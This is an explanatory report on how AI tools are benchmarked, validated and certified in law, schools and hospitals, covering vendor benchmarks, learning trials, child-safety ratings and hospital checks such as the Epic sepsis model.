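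LawSites' *Some Thoughts on Harvey's Launch of LAB* (2026) calls the benchmark the most ambitious public attempt of its kind, but notes that Harvey, a market participant, decided what counts as good legal work. Harvey also intends people to use the benchmark for training. *Recursa* (2026) used a later part of it, a made-up law firm with 46 clients and 9,288 files, to study how an agent can improve by learning from the files and from earlier tasks. This research is useful, but high scores on the public tasks are less informative when agents have practiced on them.

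### What Vals AI could and could not test

The first Vals study, in February 2025, compared legal products with a control group of lawyers on seven tasks. According to Legal IT Insider's *Harvey and CoCounsel receive top scores*, vendors volunteered and could withdraw after seeing their results, though Vals would disclose any withdrawal. They also chose which tasks to enter. Law360's *Harvey Leads In Benchmarking Study Against Human Lawyers* reports that Thomson Reuters entered four tasks and beat the lawyers in all of them.

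LexisNexis withdrew from every task except legal research, which Vals postponed to a later study. LexisNexis told Artificial Lawyer that an upgrade to its product had made the analysis out of date (*Vals Publishes Results of First Legal AI Benchmark Study*, 2025). This may well be true, since legal products change often, but a vendor with a poor score could give the same reason.

Participation was narrower in the second study, published in October 2025. It used 200 questions about US law. Legaltech Monitor's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) reports that law firms and academics graded the answers blind. The published results covered ChatGPT and three smaller vendors, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* noted that all the market leaders were missing. Artificial Lawyer's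 *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reported that at least one major vendor took part and then kept its results private.

If vendors tend to withdraw when they do badly, the published scores make legal AI look better than it is. The finding that these products beat lawyers on accuracy may be right for the products named, but it can't be extended to the market leaders. A law firm can ask any missing vendor whether it took part and what it scored.

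Vals can test general models without such permission, and much of its current legal work is of this kind. On its *LegalBench Leaderboard and Methodology* page for October 2026, the top three models scored 88.56%, 88.51% and 88.30% on a set of short legal reasoning tasks. These differences are too small to help anyone choose between the models, let alone between products built on them. Vals also runs Harvey's LAB on tasks that Harvey has not released, using Harvey's grading rules and making some changes of its own. This checks vendors' claims about their scores, but not Harvey's criteria.

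Neither the vendors nor Vals seems to have shown that better scores predict fewer mistakes in clients' cases. A large firm that uses several tools could check this by comparing each tool's score with the number of serious corrections supervising lawyers make to its drafts.

### The case for private test sets

Vendors have good reasons to keep test questions private. Published questions can end up in training data, and Guha and colleagues acknowledge that an organisation releasing its questions may have to write new ones for the next round. Private tests can also be more realistic, because lawyers' duty of confidentiality prevents them from publishing most client documents, and vendors can employ people who know the work. For example, a former antitrust partner at a large firm wrote a CoCoBench task in which a client has just received a complaint and wants to know its possible defences.

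A vendor's own developers can see test questions that are kept secret from outsiders, so they can adjust a product after every failure until it performs better on the test than on new work. *From Testcase to Trust* (Alexander and Nodler, 2025) lists "dataset rotation" among Thomson Reuters's methods. Rotation should help, though CoCoBench also has a fixed core of tasks for tracking progress over time.

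A better solution is for somebody other than the seller to hold the private questions. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has done this for facial recognition since 1994. Vendors submit their systems, NIST runs them on private data, and buyers can see how each one performs on different groups of people. Guha and colleagues propose this as the model for a well-funded institution and suggest two cheaper ones:

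- **A consortium.** Public bodies would choose the tasks, academics would design the tests, law firms would provide money and graders, and developers would give technical help. MLPerf, which measures the speed of AI hardware, works somewhat like this. The danger is that large firms would steer the tests towards their own work and delay publication of the results.
- **Grants to academics.** A funder with little money would pay for narrow tests of a few systems, starting with those used by people who can't afford a lawyer.

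The comparison with facial recognition has limits. Whether two photographs show the same person has a definite answer that doesn't vary by county, but a legal test needs regular updates and lawyers who may disagree about the answers. NIST has also had budget cuts, and Guha and colleagues doubt that a federal body could write good tests of state law. The grants look most achievable, and they would go first to the people least able to check a tool themselves.

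### People without lawyers

At least one side has no lawyer in about three-quarters of the roughly 20 million civil cases filed in US state courts each year. AI developers often say that their systems could help these people. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (Lou and Shin, 2026) argues that existing benchmarks can't support this claim, because a legal expert has already selected the relevant facts and stated the question clearly. A good score is therefore an upper bound on how well the model will work for users. People without lawyers need to know the lower bound, which is how well it works when someone describes an eviction out of order, leaves out the date of the notice and misunderstands the law.

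Lou and Shin altered 100 multiple-choice questions from LEXam, a benchmark of law school exams. They added a typing error every two, three or four words, surrounded the question with sentences about beautiful scenery, or scattered such sentences through it. Three small OpenAI models (GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-4o-mini) were generally less accurate on the altered questions, and their ranking changed.

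Lou and Shin rightly call this "far from definitive". With 100 questions, each accuracy figure has a margin of error of up to about ten points, so some of the changes in ranking may be due to chance. The models were small and are now old. Most people make far fewer typing errors than one every two words, and the experiment did not test the more serious problems of missing facts and false assumptions. The experiment supports the idea that clean questions give overly optimistic scores, but it does not establish by how much.

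Missing facts probably matter more. Lou and Shin cite a study in which models assumed an omitted detail without saying so 41.1% of the time. In another study, training models to reason better made them 24% worse on average at declining questions they could not answer. If that also happens in law, benchmark scores could rise while advice to people without lawyers gets worse. This is plausible, but nobody has yet measured it.

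Vals AI and NextLadder Ventures have begun to test what such people need. *AI Legal Benchmark Finds Local Referrals Lag Behind Legal Explanations* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the 23 models they tested met only 30% to 50% of the criteria for directing users to local services, a weakness that an exam benchmark would not detect. The models did better at explaining the law.

### Whether the cited law supports the claim

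A model can also give a wrong answer with a genuine citation. Taranukhin and Shwartz's *Position: Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) gives the example of someone who has lost a federal case against the Department of Veterans Affairs and asks a chatbot whether they have 30 days to appeal. The chatbot answers yes and cites Rule 4(a)(1)(A) of the Federal Rules of Appellate Procedure. That rule exists and sets a 30-day deadline for appeals, but Rule 4(a)(1)(B) allows 60 days when a federal agency is a party. Someone who believes the chatbot on day 35 may give up an appeal they could still file.

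Taranukhin and Shwartz propose checking every claim that could change what a user does. A claim has "warrant" if its source exists, supports the claim, applies in the right jurisdiction and circumstances, is still current, and has the legal force the answer gives it. A dissenting opinion, for instance, can't establish what the law is. Graders would separately judge whether the chatbot should have answered, asked for a missing fact, given a warning, corrected a false assumption or declined. A chatbot that refused everything would make no unwarranted claims but would fail this second test.

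The proposal also weights mistakes by the harm they could do:

weighted error = total weight of unsupported claims / total weight of all claims

Suppose an answer contains three background claims with a weight of 1 each and a deadline with a weight of 5. If only the deadline is wrong, the simple error rate is 1/4, or 25%, but the weighted error rate is 5/8, or 62.5%. The result depends heavily on the weights, so Taranukhin and Shwartz want legally trained reviewers to help set them before testing begins.

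Taranukhin and Shwartz tried the method on six questions, with three answers to each, and checked 42 pairs of claims and sources. All 18 answers passed the checks for whether a source existed and was on topic. Five of the six answers that stated a general rule failed the test of warrant, and all six refusals failed the test of whether the chatbot had responded suitably. These results were largely predetermined, because they wrote the answers themselves to illustrate the problem. They say the pilot shows only that graders can apply the labels, not how often real systems fail.

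Neither this method nor Lou and Shin's has been validated. Lou and Shin did not use messages from real litigants, and Taranukhin and Shwartz did not test a working product or compare their scores with harm to users. The warrant proposal still deserves more attention from lawyers because it describes a mistake they already recognise. The Polish exam drafts that cited real statutes on the wrong issues would have failed its test, though GPT-4o gave them high marks.

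Taranukhin and Shwartz say that checking for warrant would not be worth the extra work if it rarely changed the verdict reached through simpler citation checks. They suggest testing this with 20 to 50 questions, answers from several public systems and two graders per answer. A full benchmark of 250 questions would take an estimated 125 to 250 hours of expert time, compared with the 15,000 hours that Thomson Reuters reports for CoCoBench.

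## Education: quality checklists against trials of learning

A school that buys an AI tutor wants pupils to learn to find answers without it, whereas a law firm wants its research tool to give correct answers. Correct replies can even hinder learning, because a pupil who copies them gets less practice. Schools can measure learning fairly easily by testing pupils without the tutor, so validation should be easier in education than in medicine or law. Even so, most frameworks for schools rely on expert opinion and suppliers' paperwork.

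Unvalidated evaluation frameworks in education predate chatbots. *EdTech Quality Frameworks and Standards Review* (Foster, McLemore and colleagues, 2023), commissioned by England's Department for Education (DfE), examined 74 frameworks for judging educational technology, or edtech. For the 48 that came from organisations rather than academic studies, it recorded how much the developers disclosed about their evidence. Seven developers mentioned no evidence, six made only general claims such as "based on research", and seven described their methods fully. Only "a small minority" of frameworks had evidence that they were useful. The disclosure counts measure openness rather than quality, as Foster and colleagues point out, and a developer who disclosed everything might still never have measured learning.

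### What schools can consult

The most detailed requirements are in the Department for Education's *Generative AI* (2026), a set of product safety standards that the ministry last updated on 19 January 2026. It has 13 sections, including four new ones on cognitive development, emotional and social development, mental health, and manipulation.

The section on cognitive development deals most directly with learning. An AI tutor should start with hints, ask the pupil to try a step, and show a full solution only after "a genuine learner attempt". It should also report cognitive offloading, which means letting the system do the thinking, for example by pasting text into an answer box. Developers should publish a plan for monitoring the product's effect on children's development, with outcome measures and review intervals. But the department does not name a test of learning or a result that would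 count as failure.

According to the Department for Education's slides *Generative AI in Education* (2026), officials drew on literature reviews, expert interviews, talks with technology companies, and discussions in schools with more than 1,000 pupils. This is good evidence of content validity, and the pupils' involvement compares well with the IMPACT panel in medicine, which included no patients. The slides mention no comparison between products that meet the standards and those that don't.

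Suppliers have begun to declare their own compliance. Nine days after the update, Teachmate (2026) published a table of how it meets each standard. Its chief executive and technology chief helped the department refine those standards. 2Simple's *Purple Mash AI Alignment with DfE Generative AI* labels the company's product both "Aligned" and "Not applicable" on cognitive development and mental health. "Not applicable" is fair, because only teachers use the tool and those sections cover products for pupils. But a head teacher who counted the "Aligned" labels would credit the product with protections that it doesn't need and that nobody has tested.

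In *Student Voice and the EdTech Product Safety Expectations*, Davies (2026) suspected that many tools in schools did not yet meet the new sections, though he gave no count. The EDDS Institute, which audits edtech and so has an interest in the matter, told Parliament that assurance based on suppliers' own reports does not "test whether systems operate safely in real-world conditions". Suppliers may also interpret the same standard differently. The University of Oxford's *Call for Submissions* invites imagined products and conversations that illustrate what the standards mean in practice.

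In November 2026 the department opened a consultation on a certification scheme. Lucas (2026), in *Ed tech certification scheme*, reports that the government would run the scheme, that it would focus on whether products meet safety requirements, and that ministers may make it compulsory if few suppliers join. The proposals cover AI tutoring tools, according to Tes' *DfE sets out edtech safety standards* (2026). A certificate would be more credible than a supplier's own table if the assessors test the product themselves. It would still be unknown whether certified products do less harm.

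American schools have two well-known alternatives. One is the SAFE framework (safety, accountability, fairness and efficacy), promoted by the EDSAFE AI Alliance, a coalition first convened in 2020. The alliance's *S.A.F.E. Benchmarks* describes how the framework's developers combined more than 24 existing frameworks, starting in 2021. THE Journal's *EdSAFE AI Alliance Relaunched to Promote AI 'Safety' in Education* (2023) gives the definition of efficacy as "demonstrable learning outcomes from the use of AI technology", which is the right thing to ask for. The National Parents Union's *A Parents Guide to AI Advocacy in Education* (2025) lists items under the other headings, such as data security, less biased algorithms and teacher training.

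SAFE does not include a method for demonstrating those outcomes. In *AI in K–12 Education*, Alfuth (2026), whose organisation sits on the alliance's steering committee, calls it a roadmap for policy and practice. A school district can use it that way without testing any product. The alliance seems to recognise the gap. *Future-Proofing Human Flourishing* (2026), a joint paper by Arizona State University and EDSAFE, argues for a 15-domain benchmark based on the science of learning, but the benchmark has not yet been built.

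The other American option is a set of five quality indicators. ISTE's *Coalition of Leading Education Organizations Introduces Five Quality Indicators* (2024) announced them on behalf of seven education technology organisations, which wanted to save each school system from having to review every product itself. Digital Promise's *EdTech Quality Collaborative* page describes a good product as safe, evidence-based, inclusive, usable and interoperable (able to exchange data with a school's other systems).

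"Safe" here means the product protects pupils' data. A chatbot could meet that definition and still give a pupil advice on hiding an eating disorder. The evidence indicator is stricter because it uses the tiers in the Every Student Succeeds Act (ESSA), a US education law. The top tier requires a well-run randomised trial, but the bottom tier requires only a research-based reason to expect the product to work and plans to study it. A school that sees "ESSA evidence" in a brochure should therefore ask which tier the product meets.

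Richard Culatta, ISTE's chief executive, told Education Week (2024), "An ed-tech company can't validate itself." The same is true of frameworks. ISTE and Digital Promise both certify products, so they are well placed to check whether pupils learn more with certified products than with others. Neither they, the DfE nor EDSAFE seems to have published such a comparison.

### Scoring the tutor's replies

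Developers of AI tutors use benchmarks that test teaching more closely. MathTutorBench, which Macina, Daheim and colleagues published in 2025, tests whether a model can solve a mathematics problem, understand a pupil's mistake, and write a helpful reply. The open-ended replies are graded by a model trained to distinguish expert teachers' replies from novices'. Models that were good at solving problems were not necessarily good at teaching, so an ordinary mathematics benchmark would be a poor way to choose a tutor.

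TutorBench, from Scale AI (Srinivasa and colleagues, 2025), has 1,490 examples at high-school and advanced level. In each, the model has to explain something to a confused student, give feedback on written work, or offer a hint. An LLM judge marks each reply against a rubric written for that example. None of the 16 models in the original test scored above 56%.

In *LearnLM: Improving Gemini for Learning* (2024), Google tested LearnLM, a version of its Gemini model trained for teaching. Education experts played pupils in set scenarios. Experts then compared the resulting conversations with those of other models and preferred LearnLM to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

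In all three evaluations, graders assess what the tutor writes, and none of the evaluations compares the scores with what pupils later know. The criteria are sensible. Most teachers would agree, for example, that a tutor should find a pupil's misconception before correcting it. But a good question that an expert playing a pupil would willingly answer may only prompt a bored 14-year-old to ask for the solution.

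### Better practice, worse exams

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues measured learning directly in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2025). Their experiment involved nearly 1,000 students at a high school in Turkey in the autumn of 2023. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a mathematics topic, the students practised problems on it, and then they sat an exam on similar problems without notes or AI.

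The researchers randomly assigned classes to three conditions for the practice stage. The control group had only its books and notes. A second group also had GPT Base, which worked like the ChatGPT of the time and would give a full solution if asked. The remaining classes had GPT Tutor, which used the same model, GPT-4, with instructions to give hints rather than answers. Teachers had also given GPT Tutor the correct solution to each problem and advice on common mistakes.

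The percentages in the table are relative to the control group's score. The last two columns show what they would mean in marks if the control group had averaged 30 out of 100 at both stages, a figure invented for illustration.

| Group | Practice score | Unaided exam score | Practice, if control = 30 | Exam, if control = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48% higher | 17% lower | 44 | 25 |
| GPT Tutor | 127% higher | No significant difference | 68 | About 30 |

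Students with GPT Base did better than the control group while they had help and worse once they lost it. Bastani and colleagues conclude that these students used the chatbot as a crutch. Many asked it for the answer, even though it got these problems wrong about half the time. These students did not think they had learned less than the others, so a school that surveyed its pupils about the tool would have missed the harm.

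A framework that scored GPT Base's answers would have measured how often they were correct, so a more accurate chatbot would have scored higher even if students learned nothing from copying its answers. A framework based on students' practice scores would have been more misleading, because it would have shown a 48% improvement.

A rubric for good teaching would probably have done better, because it would have scored GPT Tutor's hints above GPT Base's solutions, the same order as the exam results. But it could not have shown how either chatbot compared with having no chatbot. Tutoring benchmarks compare AI systems with each other, and the harm appeared only in comparison with students who had books and notes. GPT Tutor would have looked excellent on a rubric and in the practice sessions, yet its students did no better in the exam than the control group.

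A checklist can still make use of a result like this. The DfE's rule against giving full solutions by default would have excluded GPT Base. The experiment supports that rule as a way to avoid harm, but provides no evidence that products that follow it will improve learning. It also doesn't isolate the rule's effect, because GPT Tutor withheld answers and also had the teachers' solutions, which GPT Base lacked.

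The experiment took place at a single school, and students sat each exam straight after practice, so the results can't show what they remembered a month later. The model is also old. A current chatbot would make far fewer mistakes in high-school mathematics, which would help students who read its explanations carefully but might also make copying more tempting.

### Trials in which pupils gained

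AI can improve learning, especially when a person stays involved. Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) tested Tutor CoPilot, which suggests replies to human tutors during online lessons, in a randomised trial with 900 tutors and 1,800 school pupils in the United States. Pupils whose tutors had the tool passed the short test at the end of a lesson 66% of the time, compared with 62% for the other pupils. Among pupils of lower-rated tutors, the gain was nine percentage points. The tool cost about $20 per tutor a year.

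The researchers also analysed the tutors' messages. Tutors with the tool asked more guiding questions and gave away fewer answers, both of which tutoring rubrics reward. This is some of the best available support for the rubrics, though it is indirect. The trial compared tutors with and without one tool, so it can't show whether a tool with a higher rubric score would have produced a larger gain. A test at the end of a lesson is also weak evidence of what students will know at the end of the year.

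Google has tested LearnLM with pupils as well as through expert ratings. In an exploratory trial with the education company Eedi (2025), 165 pupils at five British secondary schools got help with mathematics in online chats. A human tutor wrote the replies in some chats, and LearnLM drafted them for a human tutor to check in others. The tutors approved about 76% of the drafts with little or no change. Pupils who had LearnLM's help solved 66.2% of the first problems on the next topic, compared with 60.7% for those with a human tutor alone.

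Like the Tutor CoPilot trial, the LearnLM trial tested a single tool, so it supports using LearnLM under supervision but doesn't validate the expert ratings that preceded it.

*From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (2025), by De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues at the World Bank, found a larger effect in an after-school programme in Nigeria. For six weeks, secondary school students used a chatbot based on GPT-4 with a teacher's guidance, mainly to practise English. Their final test scores were 0.31 standard deviations higher than those of students who had applied but not won a place. That is a large effect for an education programme, but the comparison group had no extra lessons, so the trial measured the combined effect of the chatbot, the teachers and the additional hours. A school that already offers after-school English should expect a smaller gain from adding a chatbot.

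These trials are consistent with the Turkish one because they tested different tools, and in the three successful ones an adult checked the replies or guided the session. A school that plans to let pupils use a chatbot alone at home can't assume it will get the same results.

### Harm that an exam can't measure

A pupil can do well in mathematics with a chatbot that responds badly when the pupil mentions self-harm. Trials of learning don't measure those responses, so frameworks need separate criteria for child safety, supported by their own evidence.

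Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that rates media for families, has the most developed system of ratings. Its *How we conduct AI risk assessments* explains that researchers talk with the product while posing as teenagers, who range from curious to vulnerable to provocative. Where possible, they use an account set up for a child, with the protections turned on. They often repeat a prompt to see how much the replies vary.

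The researchers rate the product against eight principles, such as fairness and responsible use of data. They also test for "Red Line" harms, which include helping with suicide, grooming and disordered eating. They rate each harm they find by its likelihood and severity. A severe harm makes the risk "High" even if it is unlikely, and "Unacceptable" if it is any more likely than that. Unlike the average scores used in medicine, the overall rating doesn't let good privacy make up for a dangerous reply about suicide.

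The final rating depends on the judgment of the researchers and their advisers, and the organisation does not report how often two teams would give the same product the same rating. It takes funding from industry, including some of the companies whose products it rates. It discloses this funding and says it keeps control of its results.

One of its thresholds is more precise. A product must currently detect at least 95% of clear disclosures of a crisis. Common Sense Media defends this by saying that "vigilance rather than precision" is the right standard when a missed case could be fatal. That is reasonable, but vigilance has a cost for the staff who read the alerts. Suppose that 10 of a school's 1,000 pupils are in crisis, and that the system flags 95% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the others. It will flag

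0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 990 = 9.5 + 49.5 = 59 pupils

and only about one in six of them will be in crisis. If staff begin to skim the alerts, they may miss the pupils who need them. A threshold for detection should therefore come with a measured rate of false alarms.

The same trade-off affects the DfE's standards, which list signs of distress that a product should detect, including night-time use and repeated refusals to end a session. Either sign could come from a pupil in crisis or from one finishing homework due the next morning. The department does not say how many distressed pupils a product should catch or how many false alarms are acceptable.

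Common Sense Media's *AI products need a key benchmark* compares the organization's ratings to the crash tests that have made cars safer. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which crash-tests cars in the United States, has checked its ratings against road deaths and found that drivers of well-rated cars were less likely to die in similar crashes. Common Sense Media has not reported checking its ratings against later harm to children.

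Existing safeguards in schools give a reason to want a trial. In *School Issued Devices Should Not Rely on Filtering Alone*, Powell describes recent press reports of children who encountered grooming, self-harm content and pornography on school-issued devices. The UK Safer Internet Centre accredits web filters, but Powell writes that accreditation "is not a guarantee." The reports don't show whether the filters in those schools were accredited, or whether accredited filters fail less often.

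The data for such a check on AI products may soon exist, because the DfE expects products for pupils to record prompts and replies and to alert staff to possible safeguarding problems. Safeguarding staff from a group of schools could review a sample of conversations from several products, including conversations that raised no alert. The schools could then compare each product's rate of bad replies with its rating. They would need to limit access strictly, since the conversations may include very private things that children have written.

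### Faster evidence

Suppliers reply that trials take too long. The model behind an AI tutor may change within a term, so a trial of last year's version may not apply to the product on sale. *Approaches to developing the education technology EdTech impact testbed scoping report* describes how the industry has therefore struggled to produce good evidence of impact, and how schools that have to decide without it may buy tools that don't help or that cause harm.

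The objection is fair for trials that wait for national exam results, but weaker for the Turkish experiment, in which each 90-minute session ended with its own exam. A supplier could repeat that design whenever it changes its model, with some classes using the new version, some the old one and some neither. The last group is essential because, without one in the Turkish experiment, GPT Tutor's students would have appeared to gain from the chatbot. A second short test two weeks later would show whether any difference lasts.

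Small effects require many pupils. For comparing two pass rates, a common rule of thumb for the number needed in each group is

n ≈ 16 × p × (1 − p) / d²

where p is the average pass rate and d is the difference to detect. To detect the four-point gain from Tutor CoPilot, with p at 0.64, a trial would need about 16 × 0.64 × 0.36 / 0.04² ≈ 2,300 pupils in each group if each took one test. Pupils in the same class tend to get similar results, which raises the number further. One school can't manage this alone, but a supplier with hundreds of schools could, by giving a new feature to a random half of them a few weeks before the rest.

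Suppliers could also watch for warning signs between trials. The DfE already expects products to report how often pupils offload their thinking, and a sudden rise after an update would be a good reason to look closer. Pupils who have given up also ask for few answers, so researchers would have to show that a low rate goes with better unaided scores across several products before anyone treats it as proof of learning.

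## How hospitals choose and check AI tools

Like schools, hospitals often have to choose an AI tool before anyone has run a trial of the version on sale, so they do much of the checking themselves. In September 2025, two US organisations, the Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), published advice on how to do this in *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)*. The Joint Commission is the main accreditor of US hospitals, and CHAI is a clinician-led group with members from industry. *RUAIH* does not set an order for the work, but a hospital that followed it could choose and check the chatbot from the opening example in six steps: vendor documents, a committee checklist, security and legal review, local validation, a pilot, and monitoring.

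### The steps of a purchase

The hospital starts by asking the vendor for documents. The Joint Commission and CHAI advise asking how the vendor tested the tool for its intended use, which groups of patients it checked for bias, and whether it will test the tool on a sample that resembles the hospital's patients. They suggest collecting the answers on a model card, a standard summary of a tool's testing, risks and limitations. The brochure's 92% also comes from the vendor, which chose the framework and decided to publish the result, so the committee should ask what other tests the vendor ran.

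A committee then works through a checklist, which may come from a published framework. Several groups usually share this work. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025), a US government brief, covers hospitals that use predictive AI, which is software that estimates risks, such as a patient's risk of deteriorating. Of these hospitals, 66% made a dedicated committee or task force accountable for evaluating the software, 60% named department leaders and 41% named IT staff. About a quarter named four groups. Having several groups helps because a nurse and a programmer will notice different problems, but each group may assume that another has looked at the tool's mistakes.

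Security and legal staff check how the vendor will protect patients' data. The Joint Commission and CHAI recommend contracts that limit what the vendor may do with the data, forbid re-identifying patients and let the hospital audit the vendor. They also advise agreeing, before signing, on who will monitor the tool. These steps don't test whether a chatbot gives safe advice, but the contract can determine whether the hospital finds out when the advice gets worse, for example by requiring the vendor to give notice before replacing the model.

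In local validation, reviewers read what the chatbot writes to the hospital's own patients, as the nurses did with the 500 replies in the opening example. Reviewers could borrow criteria from a published rubric, but the hospital would still have to decide how many bad replies, and what kinds, it will accept.

A pilot shows how staff use a tool, but if the participants are unusually keen, it can miss the mistakes of people who use the tool only occasionally. Yuksel (2025), in *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records*, describes a European university hospital that built its own assistant to help doctors search and summarise records. In a one-month pilot, 28 doctors had 482 conversations, or about 17 each. After the hospital made the assistant available to everyone, 1,028 people had 14,910 conversations in five months, or about three per person per month. Some of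 them probably joined late, which lowers the average, but the pilot doctors still seem to have been unusually keen.

Users of the assistant also gave less feedback after the pilot, so Yuksel recommends adding automated monitoring. A hospital that relies on complaints could wrongly assume a tool is safe because few people report problems. The Joint Commission and CHAI advise checking tools that influence clinical decisions more often than those that help with paperwork, and repeating the checks when the vendor updates the model.

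They also want hospitals to report AI-related incidents confidentially to an independent body, so that others can learn from them. These reports could eventually help researchers test frameworks by showing which tools had caused harm. Voluntary reports would not give a reliable rate of harm, since a hospital that reports many incidents may just be better at noticing them.

Published frameworks therefore matter mainly in the first two steps, when the vendor reports a score from one in its documents and the committee draws on one for its checklist. The evidence about the hospital's own patients comes from local validation, the pilot and monitoring, which take the most work.

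### The Epic sepsis model

The best-known example of the need to test a tool locally is a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Its developer, Epic, sells the electronic record system used by 52.3% of the hospitals in *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025). Hundreds of US hospitals had adopted the model by 2021, when Wong, Otles and colleagues published an independent test of it in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, based on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan.

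They found an AUROC of 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that the model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model would score 1. At 0.63, the model would rank the wrong patient higher in 37% of such pairs.

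AUROC does not show what a nurse on the ward would experience, because that depends on the score at which the system sends an alert. At the score the Michigan researchers examined, the model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, yet it flagged 18% of all patients. Only about one in eight flagged patients had sepsis.

Bielick and colleagues cite the case to support their principle of local testing. The model may do better or worse at another hospital than it did in Michigan, so a hospital in Ohio can't learn from either Epic's figure or Michigan's how many cases the model would miss there.

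In 2022, STAT News reported that Epic had revised the model and was advising hospitals to train it on their own data before using it. That was a sensible response, but in 2024, 80% of hospitals using predictive AI still had at least one model from the company that supplied their record system, according to Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues. One faulty model could therefore reach many hospitals at once.

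### How many hospitals check

The most frequently cited figures on local checks come from a January 2025 *Health Affairs* study by Paige Nong and colleagues, which used a 2023 American Hospital Association survey. Of the hospitals that used predictive models, 61% had checked accuracy on their own data and 44% had checked for bias, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*.

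Later papers sometimes misstate the size of the group. Bielick and colleagues describe 2,425 hospitals "using predictive models", but the University of Minnesota, where Nong works, says 2,425 hospitals took part in the survey. MedTech Dive reports that 1,696 used the models. The percentages refer to this smaller group.

The 61% and 44% also seem to count only hospitals that checked most or all of their models. Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues analysed the same survey and the next year's, and separated thorough checking from occasional checking:

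| Check on the hospital's own data | 2023, at least a few models | 2023, most or all models | 2024, at least a few models | 2024, most or all models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 63% | 82% | 71% |
| Bias | 73% | 44% | 74% | 57% |
| Performance after deployment | Not asked | Not asked | 79% | 58% |

In 2023, some of these hospitals checked most or all of their models for bias and another 29% checked some of them, so the claim that fewer than half check for bias is too pessimistic. By 2024, considerably more hospitals were checking most or all of their models.

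Hospitals were more likely to test models locally if they had high operating margins, belonged to a larger system or built their own models, Healthcare Dive reports. Hospitals checked models used for billing or outpatient follow-up less often than those used to predict risks for inpatients. Nong and colleagues suspect that managers wrongly see administrative tools as low-risk. A scheduling model that predicts missed appointments, for instance, could lead a clinic to double-book the patients who already find it hardest to get care.

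These surveys rely on hospitals' own reports and don't show how good the checks were. A hospital that compared a model's output with 50 charts could give the same answer as one that followed 5,000 patients. Among hospitals using predictive AI in 2024, 82% reported that its accuracy had been evaluated and 15% did not know, which leaves about 3% that said nobody had evaluated it. About half of the hospitals invited that year responded. The researchers adjusted for differences in size, location and ownership, but hospitals that answer surveys may also be better organised than those that don't.

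Less is known about how hospitals evaluate generative AI, such as chatbots and tools that draft notes. Everson and colleagues found that in the 2024 survey, 31.5% of 2,174 hospitals had a language model built into their record system and another 24.7% planned to add one within a year. They had no data on how hospitals evaluated these models, so they looked at whether the same hospitals routinely checked their predictive AI for accuracy, for bias and after deployment.

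The published percentages imply that about 23% of the hospitals using both kinds of AI did none of the three checks on most of their predictive models. These hospitals may have been more careful with generative AI, but it is harder to evaluate. A hospital can compare a sepsis score with the patient's later diagnosis, but somebody has to read and judge a drafted reply.

Hospitals that did all three checks were less likely to be using generative AI already (40%) than those that did only one (61%) or two (55%). Many of them planned to start within a year. The most careful hospitals may have waited, but the survey can't show that checking caused the delay.

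Newer surveys mostly measure adoption. In 2026, 75% of 120 US health systems used at least one AI application, up from 59% in 2025, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Health system AI adoption surges in 2026 with execs reporting increased ROI*. The American Hospital Association (2026) again asks about AI in its annual survey. There seem to be no national figures yet on how US hospitals check generative AI.

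### Checking the hospital instead of the tool

In June 2026, the Joint Commission launched a voluntary certification for how hospitals manage AI, covering governance, data management, risk and bias, monitoring, and staff training and transparency. The programme does not validate or certify individual products (Fierce Healthcare, *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations*) or assess whether a particular use of AI is appropriate (Hooper Lundy, *Joint Commission Launches AI Governance Certification for Health Care*, 2026).

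In an interview with Healthcare Dive, the commission's Ken Grubbs said that a hospital should have a governance structure, a register of its AI products, a record of changes to those products and a way to monitor them. His colleague William Walders said that they had considered specifying who should sit on the governance committee but decided against it, because in a small hospital the chief operating officer may also be the person who fixes the boiler. This flexibility allows small hospitals to be certified, but the certificate is less informative because certified hospitals may do very different amounts of testing.

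Hackensack Meridian Health (2026), a large network in New Jersey, was the first health system to earn the certificate. *Hackensack Meridian Health first to earn Joint Commission’s responsible health AI certification* (Hughes, 2026) reports that the network had been refining its AI governance for years. If certified hospitals have fewer AI incidents, the reason may be that well-run hospitals applied first, which could complicate any later attempt to validate the programme.

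URAC, an independent accreditor, launched a similar programme in 2025 with separate standards for organisations that develop AI and those that use it. URAC's chief executive, Shawn Griffin, says in Fierce Healthcare's *URAC starts AI accreditation for users and developers of health AI* that reviewers ask how an organisation vets, rates and monitors its tools. By September 2026, URAC had accredited eight organisations, none of which appears to be a hospital. They work in areas such as pharmacy, online mental health care and medical review.

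Accreditation can change what an organisation does. Pennic (2026), in *URAC Awards First Health Care Artificial Intelligence Accreditations*, reports that URAC's review prompted RediMinds, a consulting firm and one of the first three organisations accredited, to introduce formal rules on staff use of unapproved AI and restrict what staff may type into public chatbots. These changes could stop an employee from pasting a patient's records into a public chatbot. Gaikwad (2026), in *Under the Microscope*, a first-hand account of the process, likewise presents URAC's programme as a way to ensure trustworthy governance.

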